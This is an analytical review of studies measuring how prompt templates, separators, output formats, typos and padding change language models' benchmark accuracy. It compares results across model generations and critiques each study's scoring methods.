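*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict Hua and colleagues, whose paper came out a month later. It tested eight open models on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using formats built like those of Sclar and colleagues. Each model was scored in two ways, by which option it gave the highest probability and by whether its generated answer exactly matched the correct one. For all eight models, the exact-match scores varied more with format than the probability-based scores did.

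The paper prints twice the standard deviation. Halved, and in percentage points, the results are:

| Model | Generated: accuracy | Generated: SD | Ranked: accuracy | Ranked: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48 | 14 | 58 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 16 | 66 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46 | 5.5 | 46 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56 | 6.5 | 57 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 5.5 | 63 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49 | 6 | 55 | 4 |
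| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59 | 6 | 61 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63 | 7 | 67 | 2 |

Under probability ranking, Gemma 2 9B has a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the study by Seleznyov and colleagues and 28 in the study by Hua and colleagues. This gap probably comes more from the prompts than from the tasks, which also differ. Seleznyov and colleagues put two identically formatted, solved examples before each question. The examples show the model that an option follows directly after "Answer:", so the ranking compares tokens the model was likely to produce anyway. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues had no examples, and in several, the option was supposed to come later in a phrase.

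The two studies also score generated answers differently. Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match, which is one of the rigid rules that Hua and colleagues blame, and did not use a judge. The Gemma models, whose answers became much less steady when generated, also lost 10 or 11 points of accuracy. This could have happened because some formats led them to write correct answers that the matching rule rejected, or because they chose wrong answers more often. Running a judge over the same replies would distinguish these explanations. Until someone does, the advice in *When Punctuation Matters* to prefer probability ranking is sound for few-shot classification but doesn't carry over to every prompt.

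I would put the common thread this way: a method looks steady when it reads the place where the model actually puts its answer.

### When the reply itself is the failure

A judge can credit a correct answer in an odd format, but some replies contain no answer. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to format the answer strictly as `\boxed{ANSWER}`. Some replies left out the box, and others copied `\boxed{ANSWER}` word for word without filling in an answer. A judge might recover the answer from an unboxed reply, but it should mark the copied placeholder wrong, because in that case the template stopped the model from answering.

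These two failures were common enough to mislead researchers about an earlier method, which appeared to improve models by choosing which sequence of layers to run for each question. On the data split checked in the paper, all of the method's gains came from fixing the two format failures rather than from better answers.

Format failures also matter outside benchmarks, because software often reads a model's reply and may reject a correct answer that lacks the right field name. Asking for a strict format can itself make scores vary more from prompt to prompt. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 89.2 when the prompt asked only for YAML, a plain-text data notation, and 87.4 when it also specified the exact fields. The variation across prompts rose from 0.4 to 3.7. With JSON, the average barely changed, but the variation rose from 0.3 to 1.5.

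### How steady are the judges?

A lenient judge can make a model look less sensitive to format than it is. A judge that accepted every reply would give 100% in every format. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found that models used to extract answers accept some replies that people call invalid. Leniency is unlikely to explain Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice results, because their human check found a kappa of at least 0.98 between people and the judge. Kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the students agreed with one another only slightly more there (0.69 on a similar scale).

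Changing the judge made almost no difference to most of the ARC-Challenge results. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. They gave 25 judges the same items under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged to see how often a judge disagreed with itself, and subtracted that from the disagreement between the two wordings.

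Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, and by 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was true. It reduced agreement by 4.5 points when they chose the better of two responses, and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant passage. Only the first two reductions clearly exceeded the paper's 2-point threshold once the analysis allowed for similarities between judges from the same company. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran a much smaller test, comparing two instructions on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both instructions on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven, though one instruction also asked for step-by-step work.

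These results don't overturn those of Hua and colleagues. Their judge was given the reference answer, which made its task much easier than rating coherence. Its instructions also stayed the same while the tested model's template changed, so rewording couldn't have created or hidden differences between templates. But two research groups that word their judge's instructions differently could still report different accuracies for the same model.

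Some tasks let researchers avoid the problem. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), which cites the warning from Hua and colleagues, has models turn a written theory into a program. The researchers run each program on a fixed set of numerical inputs rather than using a text pattern or a judge to decide what is correct.

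## How far do template changes move scores, and has this shrunk in newer models?

Changing the template could move the scores of open models from 2023 by tens of points on some tasks. In a 2025 test with similar changes, GPT-4.1's scores moved by about 3 points on average. Newer and larger models seem steadier, but the studies differ in their tasks, scoring and number of formats. One also found a gap of more than 45 points in GPT-4o.

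### Open models in 2023

Sclar and colleagues took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. In 19 tasks the model picks from a list of options, and in the other 34 it sorts a text into one of a few classes. The researchers drew ten formats at random for each task and tested them on Meta's LLaMA-2, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon-7B. Every prompt for a task contained the same one or five worked examples in the same order, so only the format varied.

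The largest spread between templates for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points, while the median over tasks, models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. Still, a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting.

Those figures come from probability ranking. When the researchers instead required the generated text to begin with the right answer, the median spread ranged from 12 to 28 points across models. Replies that contained no valid option probably explain part of the increase. In the two Falcon models, the share of valid replies correlated with accuracy at 0.93 or higher, so the format mostly changed their scores by changing how often they gave a valid answer.

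The most extreme cases look more like a systematic mistake than lost knowledge. One task asks whether a passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. With a colon after "passage" and "answer", accuracy was 4.3%, and without the colons it was 82.6%. Random guessing among the four labels would score 25%, so with the colons the model was probably giving almost every passage the same rare label. The effect reversed under the stricter scoring of generated text, where the colons raised accuracy from 33.2% to 61.2%.

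With the search program FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues also looked for the best and worst of 320 formats in two models that were expensive to run:

| | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median spread | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean spread | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Spread in the most sensitive quarter of tasks | 29.2 or more | 14.8 or more |
| Largest spread | 87.6 | 56.2 |

LLaMA-2-70B's largest spread came from a two-option task, where it scored 92% in one format and 4% in another. A model that couldn't tell the options apart would score about 50%, so at 4% LLaMA-2-70B must have been distinguishing them and choosing the wrong one, perhaps because it read the task as asking for the opposite.

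GPT-3.5's scores were clearly steadier than LLaMA-2-70B's. The researchers scored GPT-3.5 on generated text because OpenAI did not supply the full probabilities, while they scored LLaMA-2-70B by ranking probabilities. Scoring on generated text gave larger spreads in the other models, so the difference in method is unlikely to explain why GPT-3.5 was steadier.

Sclar and colleagues concluded that larger size, instruction tuning and extra examples do not eliminate the effect, though they may reduce it. The direct evidence on tuning came from only one pair of models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. Extra examples did little for LLaMA-2-70B. With five examples instead of one, its scores still varied by at least 31 points across formats on a quarter of tasks.

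The changes were large enough to reverse which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least that much in a different format 14 percent of the time. In 76 percent of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one format could have found convincing evidence for either model.

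### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four notations

He et al. made broader changes, writing the whole prompt, including the instructions, examples and question, as plain text, Markdown, YAML or JSON. They tested two GPT-3.5 Turbo models and GPT-4-32k, all from June 2023, and GPT-4-1106-preview, from November 2023. All four are now old, but they let us compare two generations from one company on the same prompts.

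These are the gaps between the best and worst of the four notations, with the means worked out from the paper's main table:

| Test | GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4-1106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.7 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval (writing programs) | 19.6 | 54.3 | 3.7 |
| NER Finance (listing names in financial text) | 12.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| FIND (working out a hidden function) | 10.7 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
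| CodeXGLUE, Java to C# | 11.9 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| CodeXGLUE, C# to Java | 8.7 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| HumanEval-X, Java to Python | 6.8 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| **Mean** | **11.4** | **12.8** | **6.9** |
| **Mean without HumanEval** | **10.1** | **5.9** | **7.5** |

The other GPT-3.5 model, which accepts longer prompts, had almost the same results, with a mean of 11.8.

He et al. concluded that GPT-4 is steadier than GPT-3.5. The simple averages support this for GPT-4-1106 but not for GPT-4-32k, which comes out slightly worse than GPT-3.5 because of a single score on HumanEval. GPT-4-32k solved 125 of the 164 HumanEval problems (76.2%) with a plain-text prompt but 36 (21.95%) with JSON.

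When the researchers looked at the replies, they found that the model had usually written out its reasoning in plain text and stopped without writing any code. Better answer extraction could not have fixed those replies. They also don't show that JSON made the model worse at programming, since the model seldom wrote any code to judge. The researchers suggest a link to the "laziness" that OpenAI said it had fixed in a later version of GPT-4 Turbo, but that is a guess about a different model.

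The low score is a real failure, since a user who sent that prompt would have had nothing to run, but it is a poor guide to how much GPT-4-32k's scores usually varied. The paper measures variation as the average distance of a model's four scores from their mean, divided by the mean. It reports a value of at most 0.043 for GPT-4-32k, with HumanEval as an exception. The HumanEval scores give a value of about 0.32.

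The two GPT-4 models are harder to compare with each other because their scores on the three code-translation tests are swapped between the main table and the appendix. With the appendix's labels, the mean gap is 5.3 points for GPT-4-1106 and 14.4 for GPT-4-32k, or 7.7 for GPT-4-32k without HumanEval. Which model was steadier on the tests other than HumanEval therefore depends on which table is correct.

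Another weakness of those three tests is that they use BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, and don't run the translated program. A correct program with different variable names can lose points, so a format that only affects coding style can look harmful. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-3.5's performance on a code-translation task varied by up to 40 percent, but the largest gap for such a task in the paper's tables is 11.9 points, or 18 percent of the lower score.

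On MMLU, NER Finance and FIND, which avoid all these problems, the mean gap was 11.0 points for GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, 4.7 for GPT-4-32k and 4.1 for GPT-4-1106. This is the paper's best support for the claim that GPT-4 is steadier. High scores can't fully explain GPT-4's smaller gaps, because it got only about half of NER Finance right, so its score there could have moved substantially up or down.

The paper's evidence on individual answers is weaker. GPT-3.5 reportedly gave identical responses in Markdown and JSON to only 16 percent of MMLU questions, yet it answered about 50 percent correctly in Markdown and 60 percent in JSON. Even if its successes in the two formats were unrelated, it would have chosen the correct option in both on about 30 percent of questions, so replies that chose the same option in different words were probably counted as inconsistent. GPT-4 scored above 50 percent on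 this measure, perhaps partly because its replies were more uniform in style.

### The best format depends on the model

On MMLU, both GPT-3.5 models did best with JSON and worst with Markdown, and both GPT-4 models did the reverse. Switching from Markdown to JSON raised GPT-3.5-turbo-0613's score from 50.0% to 59.7% and lowered GPT-4-1106's from 81.2% to 73.9%. On NER Finance, GPT-3.5 did best with plain text and worst with YAML, and GPT-4 again did the reverse. On either test, a developer who upgraded from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and kept the format that worked best before would have been using the worst one for the new model.

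The reversal didn't happen in code translation, where plain text was the worst format for all four models on all three tests. He and colleagues also listed each model's best formats, counting formats as tied when the difference between them was not significant. To measure the overlap between two models, they divided the number of formats on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was above 0.7 for the two GPT-3.5 models and often below 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

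Some of these preferences may reflect differences in content rather than notation. The researchers meant to keep the content the same, but the YAML prompt printed for NER Finance lacks a sample answer and an instruction for sentences with no names, both of which the other three prompts include. The plain-text version also puts the instructions in a different order. GPT-3.5 may have scored low with YAML because it needed the missing sample more than GPT-4 did, rather than because of the format.

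Sclar and colleagues found little agreement between models on much smaller format changes, where missing content can't be the reason. When they compared pairs of formats, the same format was better for both LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B in 57 percent of pairs, and for both Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version in 61 percent. Chance would give 50 percent. A format that one company recommends for its own model may therefore not help with another company's model.

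The same goes for the format of the reply. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, asked GPT-3.5 and three sizes of LLaMA-2 to answer questions from 11 tasks, such as judging grammar and spotting sarcasm, in several output formats. Asking for a particular format changed at least 10 percent of the predictions. GPT-3.5 was most accurate when the prompt named no format:

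| Requested output | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No format named | 79.6% | 65.2% |
| Python list | 78.6% | 65.0% |
| JSON | 78.5% | 68.8% |
| YAML | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| XML | 74.4% | 56.2% |
| CSV | 73.2% | 63.9% |

LLaMA-2-70B did best with JSON and lost 12.6 points with XML. Turning on GPT-3.5's setting that forces valid JSON output lowered its accuracy from 78.5% to 73.2% with the same prompt. The researchers also tried to read malformed replies, so broken syntax is less likely to have caused most of these losses.

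### GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

Seleznyov and colleagues repeated the approach of Sclar and colleagues with newer models. Besides the small open models in their main study, they tested GPT-4.1 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To save money, they used only 10 of their 52 tasks for this comparison:

| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Mean spread |
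|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 1.0 | 3.2 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen were almost equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain why Qwen's spread was six times as large. DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate of the four models, but its spread was slightly larger than GPT-4.1's.

The scoring method may explain part of the gap. In the main study, Llama's and Qwen's scores varied much less under probability ranking than under exact matching, and the deviations in this table are closer to the exact-match figures. Under probability ranking, the two small models' scores might vary only about twice as much as those of the large ones.

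Although the average spread was 3 or 4 points, the spread for the two large models reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks, which is still enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the spread.

The 3.2-point spread that Seleznyov and colleagues found for GPT-4.1 is hard to compare with the 11.0 points that Sclar and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. Both studies used the same kind of formats and drew on the same collection of tasks, but Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats for the extremes, while the main comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues used only ten, which tends to give smaller spreads. Comparisons within each study are safer, and they show that GPT-3.5 was steadier than a large open model in 2023 and that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were steadier than two small models in 2025.

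These tasks are all short, and GPT-4.1's good result on them did not protect it from losing accuracy on long contracts without their formatting.

### One character between the examples

A 2025 study from Meta reached a much less reassuring conclusion. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt. They tried a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. With the number sign, the join between two examples would look roughly like this:

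```
A. Jupiter
B. Earth
C. Saturn
D. Mars
Answer:A#Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
```

The spreads over the thirty separators were often very large:

| Model | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 29.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 40.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 16.4 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | – | – |

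Su and colleagues argue that these are choices an ordinary user might make. That is true of a line break, which worked well for most of the open models, but few people would put a closing bracket between an answer and the next question. The results are better evidence of how badly an odd separator can hurt a model than of what happens in normal use.

The larger Llama model's scores varied less across templates than the smaller model's on two tests, but more on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The paper concludes that scale doesn't solve the problem, which is fair for this pair of models.

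GPT-4o's 45.6-point spread comes largely from two separators. It scored 33.0% with a question mark and 48.9% with a colon, while 27 of the other 28 separators gave between 65% and 79%. Without the question mark and colon, its spread would be 17.6 points, about the same as for the Llama models. The question mark may have lowered the score because "Answer:A?" looks like a request to check the answer. GPT-4o may have responded to the examples instead of the final question.

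The scoring could have lowered GPT-4o's score further. OpenAI's service didn't give the researchers the probabilities they needed, so they used a text pattern to find the answer in each reply. The standard pattern misread the replies, so they wrote a new one that keeps the first match it finds. If GPT-4o commented on an example before answering the real question, the scorer could have recorded the wrong letter. But the question-mark separator itself probably lowered scores too, because it also produced the lowest score for Gemma-2-9B on all three tests and for both Llama models on CommonsenseQA, and the researchers scored those models by probability ranking.

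The open models' scores may not measure knowledge. As the baseline for an attempted remedy, Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B some extra training on ordinary instruction data, after which its MMLU scores stayed between 57.0% and 58.1% under all thirty separators. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from the same family, averaged only 39.8% without the extra training. It is unlikely to contain less knowledge than the 3B model. More plausibly, it assigned a low probability to starting its reply with a bare letter, which would make its ranking of the letters unreliable. The paper gives no scores for the 3B model before the extra training, so it isn't clear whether the training made the scores so steady.

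The paper's best-known claim is that changing the separator can put any model in the lead. Its tables support this only if different models can use different separators. When the three models of similar size all use the same separator, Llama-3.1-8B never leads on MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B leads with 25 of the separators and Gemma-2-9B with five, including the line break, so which of those two scores higher can still depend on the separator.

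Separators matter most when the examples contain information that the model can't get elsewhere. In one experiment, Su and colleagues replaced the labels in a set of banking questions with meaningless codes such as "class_00", so that only the examples showed what each code meant. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied between about 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples. In another experiment, the model had to look up an entry in a list, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95%. The entry it needed had 25 percent more influence on the output with line breaks than with spaces. The line break is useful here because it marks where one example ends and the next begins, whereas a space between examples looks like any other space.

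### Differences between tasks

A model's sensitivity to formatting can vary widely between tests. Changing the separator moved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.8 points on ARC-Challenge and by more than 23 on MMLU, although both are multiple-choice tests. Sclar and colleagues found no task property that reliably predicted the spread. Prompt length, for example, had almost no correlation with it under probability ranking.

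*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on factual exams and on surveys of political views and values, using seven categories of prompt. The category had a statistically significant effect for every model on every exam and survey. For Gemma and Llama, the test statistics were much larger on the surveys than on the exams. Qwen's largest was on ARC, a science exam, and its smallest was on a political survey. These statistics grow with the number of answers as well as the size of the effect, so they show that the prompt made a difference but not how many points it moved scores.

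The 2026 study by Romanou and colleagues measures score losses, including those of frontier models, but mostly from typos, added text and other changes to the question itself.

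## How do frontier models compare in a broad test, and does reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on the same fifteen changes. Opus 4.5 lost the least accuracy and Llama 3.1 8B lost the most, but the order of the other six depends on how one averages the changes.

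### Fifteen changes to the same questions

The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes damage the text of the question. They add typos, delete common words such as "of", merge words, split words, put spaces around punctuation, or insert runs of up to ten spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds material, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
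- Paraphrasing rewords the question by changing its vocabulary, its sentence structure, or anything the paraphraser likes. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases.

Only the padding and spacing changes are close to what this report calls a template change. The typos are also much more frequent than ordinary typing errors, since the program picks each word, and then each character in a picked word, with a probability of one half.

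The main results come from six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). The instructions let the models reason freely before putting a letter inside an answer tag, and the scoring program read only the tag.

The researchers counted a change as preserving meaning if the question still had the same correct answer and all the information needed to find it. For the four word-level changes most likely to fail this test, GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered questions and found five failures, so 99.8 percent passed. In typical failures, the change broke up a phrase like "greater than" or deleted a word that related two quantities. Three experts also marked a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94 percent of the time. The check is somewhat lenient because the experts saw the original question beside the altered one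 and the tested models did not.

These are the drops in percentage points, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average of the four | Mean of all fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
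| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

Each group column shows the drop from the most harmful change in that group, and the paper's average covers only those four worst cases. The last column is the plain mean of all fifteen drops, calculated from the paper's appendix.

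Word-level damage lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points, so the frontier models had only a small advantage here. The models also had different weaknesses. Runs of extra spaces lowered Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and Qwen3-32B's by only 1.5, while typos lowered Opus's score by 4.3 points and Qwen's by 7.5.

The models differed far more in how padding affected them, and quotation marks usually lowered accuracy the most. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 76.7% to 49.4%. Padding with spaces slightly raised the scores of both commercial models.

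### How badly did GPT-5 do?

Of the two commercial models, GPT-5 lost more performance in absolute terms, but the paper's claim that it shows "the largest absolute performance declines" does not hold across all eight models. By the paper's own average, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B all lost more than GPT-5. By the plain mean, only Llama 3.1 8B did.

GPT-5 moves up in the plain mean because almost every change lowered its score by a similar amount. Ten of the twelve changes outside the padding group lowered it by between 3.6 and 5.7 points, and the other two, typos and deleted words, lowered it more. Even adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, while no other model lost more than 1.1.

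Such a uniform loss from unrelated changes may have a single cause, like a problem with the altered versions of one or two tests. The paraphrasing result fits this explanation, because GPT-5's loss varied greatly from test to test. When the researchers resampled the six tests, the 95 percent interval for its drop ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. The paper doesn't investigate the pattern, which is worth checking before concluding that GPT-5 is unusually fragile.

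GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, a setting evaluators often choose to save money. On clean questions it scored below Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, so we can infer little from these results about how GPT-5 performs at higher reasoning settings.

### Two Llama models of the same size

Llama 3.1 70B and the later Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, and their clean scores are within two points of each other, so neither size nor clean accuracy can explain much of the difference in their drops.

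Llama 3.3 70B handled material added around the question better than the older Llama 3.1 70B. Line breaks at both ends lowered Llama 3.1's score by 8.1 points but didn't lower Llama 3.3's. Adding a persona lowered Llama 3.1's score by 5.3 points and Llama 3.3's by 1.0. With worked examples in the prompt, those drops were 14.7 and 0.5 points. Llama 3.3 was no better with damaged words, losing 7.5 points compared with 7.1 for Llama 3.1.

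Meta's changes between the releases seem to have made the model better at ignoring irrelevant surrounding text but not at reading damaged text. This is only one pair of models, though, and the uncertainty intervals for their padding losses overlap.

### Variance, rankings and combined changes

The brittleness score is the share of variance that arises within the same question, including any random variation between runs. It was about one half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the two commercial ones.

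The score was above one half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that current models have similar levels of knowledge on MMLU and GPQA, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to form. For the smaller models, guessing is at least as likely an explanation of the GPQA result, as it was for Gemma-2-9B's unstable answers in the study by Hua and colleagues.

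A single formatting change altered the ranking of the models in 63 percent of cases. This figure covers only the six open models and counts any change of order, even a swap between two models that were almost tied, so the rank correlations are more informative. With six models, one swap between neighbors gives a correlation of 0.94. Changing the spaces around punctuation gave an average of 0.91, little more than the effect of one swap, while changing quotation marks gave 0.67 and changing line breaks gave 0.63.

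Some of those changes in ranking would matter to a buyer. Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points on clean questions but trailed it by 6.5 when the prompt was in quotation marks. Opus 4.5, however, stayed ahead of GPT-5 on average under all fifteen formatting changes.

Real inputs often have several faults at once, so the researchers also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with pairs of changes applied. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 points, far more than either change alone, and one change rarely offset the harm from another. The order also mattered, because the second change acts on text that the first has already altered. However, Qwen3-8B was unusually sensitive to padding, and the researchers did not test pairs on a frontier model, so the 45-point drop may be close to a worst case.

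Damaged prompts hurt performance more when the model had to write code. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut the share of problems solved from 37.2% to 0.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 47.6% to 1.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models copied the damage into their programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The intended logic is correct, but the code can't run. A person given the same prompt would probably fix the names before using them.

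### Does step-by-step reasoning protect a model?

A model that works through a problem in writing may notice a typo and restate the question correctly. Reasoning could also make its answer worse if it misreads something early and builds on the mistake.

Romanou and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.5 and three word-level changes: typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. These are its scores with and without a request to reason step by step:

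| | Clean | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced Opus 4.5's drop in accuracy by 0.41 percentage points, or 15% (the paper reports 17%). The difference is statistically significant because the test was so large, but it mostly disappears when we compare the relative increase in errors. Changes to the input raised the error rate from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases. Reasoning made the model slightly more accurate overall, though not on MathQA or TruthfulQA, but hardly any more resistant to the changes.

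The drops in this test are about half as large as in the main results, where the same three changes lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points from a clean score of 78.6%. Two differences in method could explain this. The reasoning test left out every question for which the program could not extract an answer. It also seems to pool all questions, which gives the large MMLU test most of the weight, whereas the main results count all six tests equally.

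The researchers then asked why reasoning helped so little. They had GPT-5 rate the quality of Opus 4.5's reasoning from 0 to 100, and the altered questions lowered the rating by about 2 points. Answers were also correct more often when the reasoning was rated higher. They conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when changes to the question don't make the reasoning itself worse. That is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular because the rating prompt gave GPT-5 the correct answer, so it could give reasoning a lower rating for leading to a wrong answer.

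### Typing errors with thinking on and off

Many recent models have a built-in thinking mode, in which they write a long private chain of reasoning before replying. Researchers can switch this mode on and off to test its effect without changing the model.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, did this with Qwen3-8B on 164 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They imitated typing mistakes and also had a language model rewrite the questions as people might say them aloud. Thinking raised accuracy on the clean problems from 78.7% to 88.4%. These are the drops from each of those scores:

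| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letters | 7.3 | about 0 |
| Neighboring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Added "um" and similar fillers | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Conversational rewrite | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Rewrite as a prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed rewrite | 27.0 | 33.5 |

(On the same benchmark, Romanou and colleagues give Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, a clean score of only 65.1%. Their standard scoring script may have missed many correct answers, so the 45 points that Qwen3-32B lost there to padding may not all be failures of arithmetic.)

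Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that thinking repairs changes that leave the original tokens in place. That fits the fillers but not the wrong letters, which thinking repaired best even though they break up tokens. A simpler explanation is that a model can work out a misspelled word from its context but can't recover a missing fact. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, wrote the compressed versions, which were 38 percent shorter than the originals across all the tests. Compression changed the question in some of them. In the wider study of five models, compression lowered accuracy by a relative 24 percent, and by 15 percent among items whose question a judge considered unchanged.

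The smaller differences in the table mean little, because one problem is worth 0.6 points and rerunning the same clean questions flipped 7.5 percent of answers in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. The near disappearance of the typing losses is harder to attribute to chance.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, lost more accuracy with reasoning on. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made one character-level edit in each of 10% of the words in four tests of reading, common sense and mathematics. On the clean questions, GPT-5.4 was about 91% accurate with reasoning either off or set to high. Replacing a character with one from a neighboring key lowered accuracy by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points with it on high. Swapping two adjacent characters lowered it by 5.0 and 8.7 points, respectively.

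The paper describes 14.7 points as the largest loss from keyboard errors in any setup it tested, but that is effectively tied with Llama-3.1-8B's loss of 14.6. Even with reasoning on, GPT-5.4 lost less on swapped characters than all four small open models.

The conflict with the Qwen3-8B result may come partly from how the two studies treated numbers in the questions. Hu and colleagues left all numbers intact. Zhu and colleagues trace the failures on GSM8K mainly to damaged numbers, so their program must have altered some of them. If the program changes 48 apples to 49, the problem has a new right answer, and careful reasoning will lead to that answer instead of the one in the answer key. This could explain why reasoning failed to help GPT-5.4, but not why it made the loss larger.

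The size of the effect is also uncertain. With the same share of words mistyped, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K drops by 5, 18 or 38 points in different experiments in the paper. The smallest samples gave the largest drop, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain such large differences. I would want the GPT-5.4 result repeated with numbers left intact before advising anyone to turn reasoning off.

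GPT-5.4 is the newest closed model in any of these studies. None of them includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, which came later.

### Causal questions and ethical dilemmas

Two other 2026 studies varied the content or wording of questions rather than their layout and give a broader idea of what reasoning can stabilize.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, described two independent causes of one effect to more than 20 models and asked how likely one of these events was, given the others. In some versions they replaced meaningful names such as "interest rates" with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", and in some they inserted irrelevant sentences. Because the questions have no single right answer, the researchers measured how coherent the answers were. They fitted a small mathematical model of cause and effect to ten of a language model's eleven judgments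 and checked how well it predicted the eleventh.

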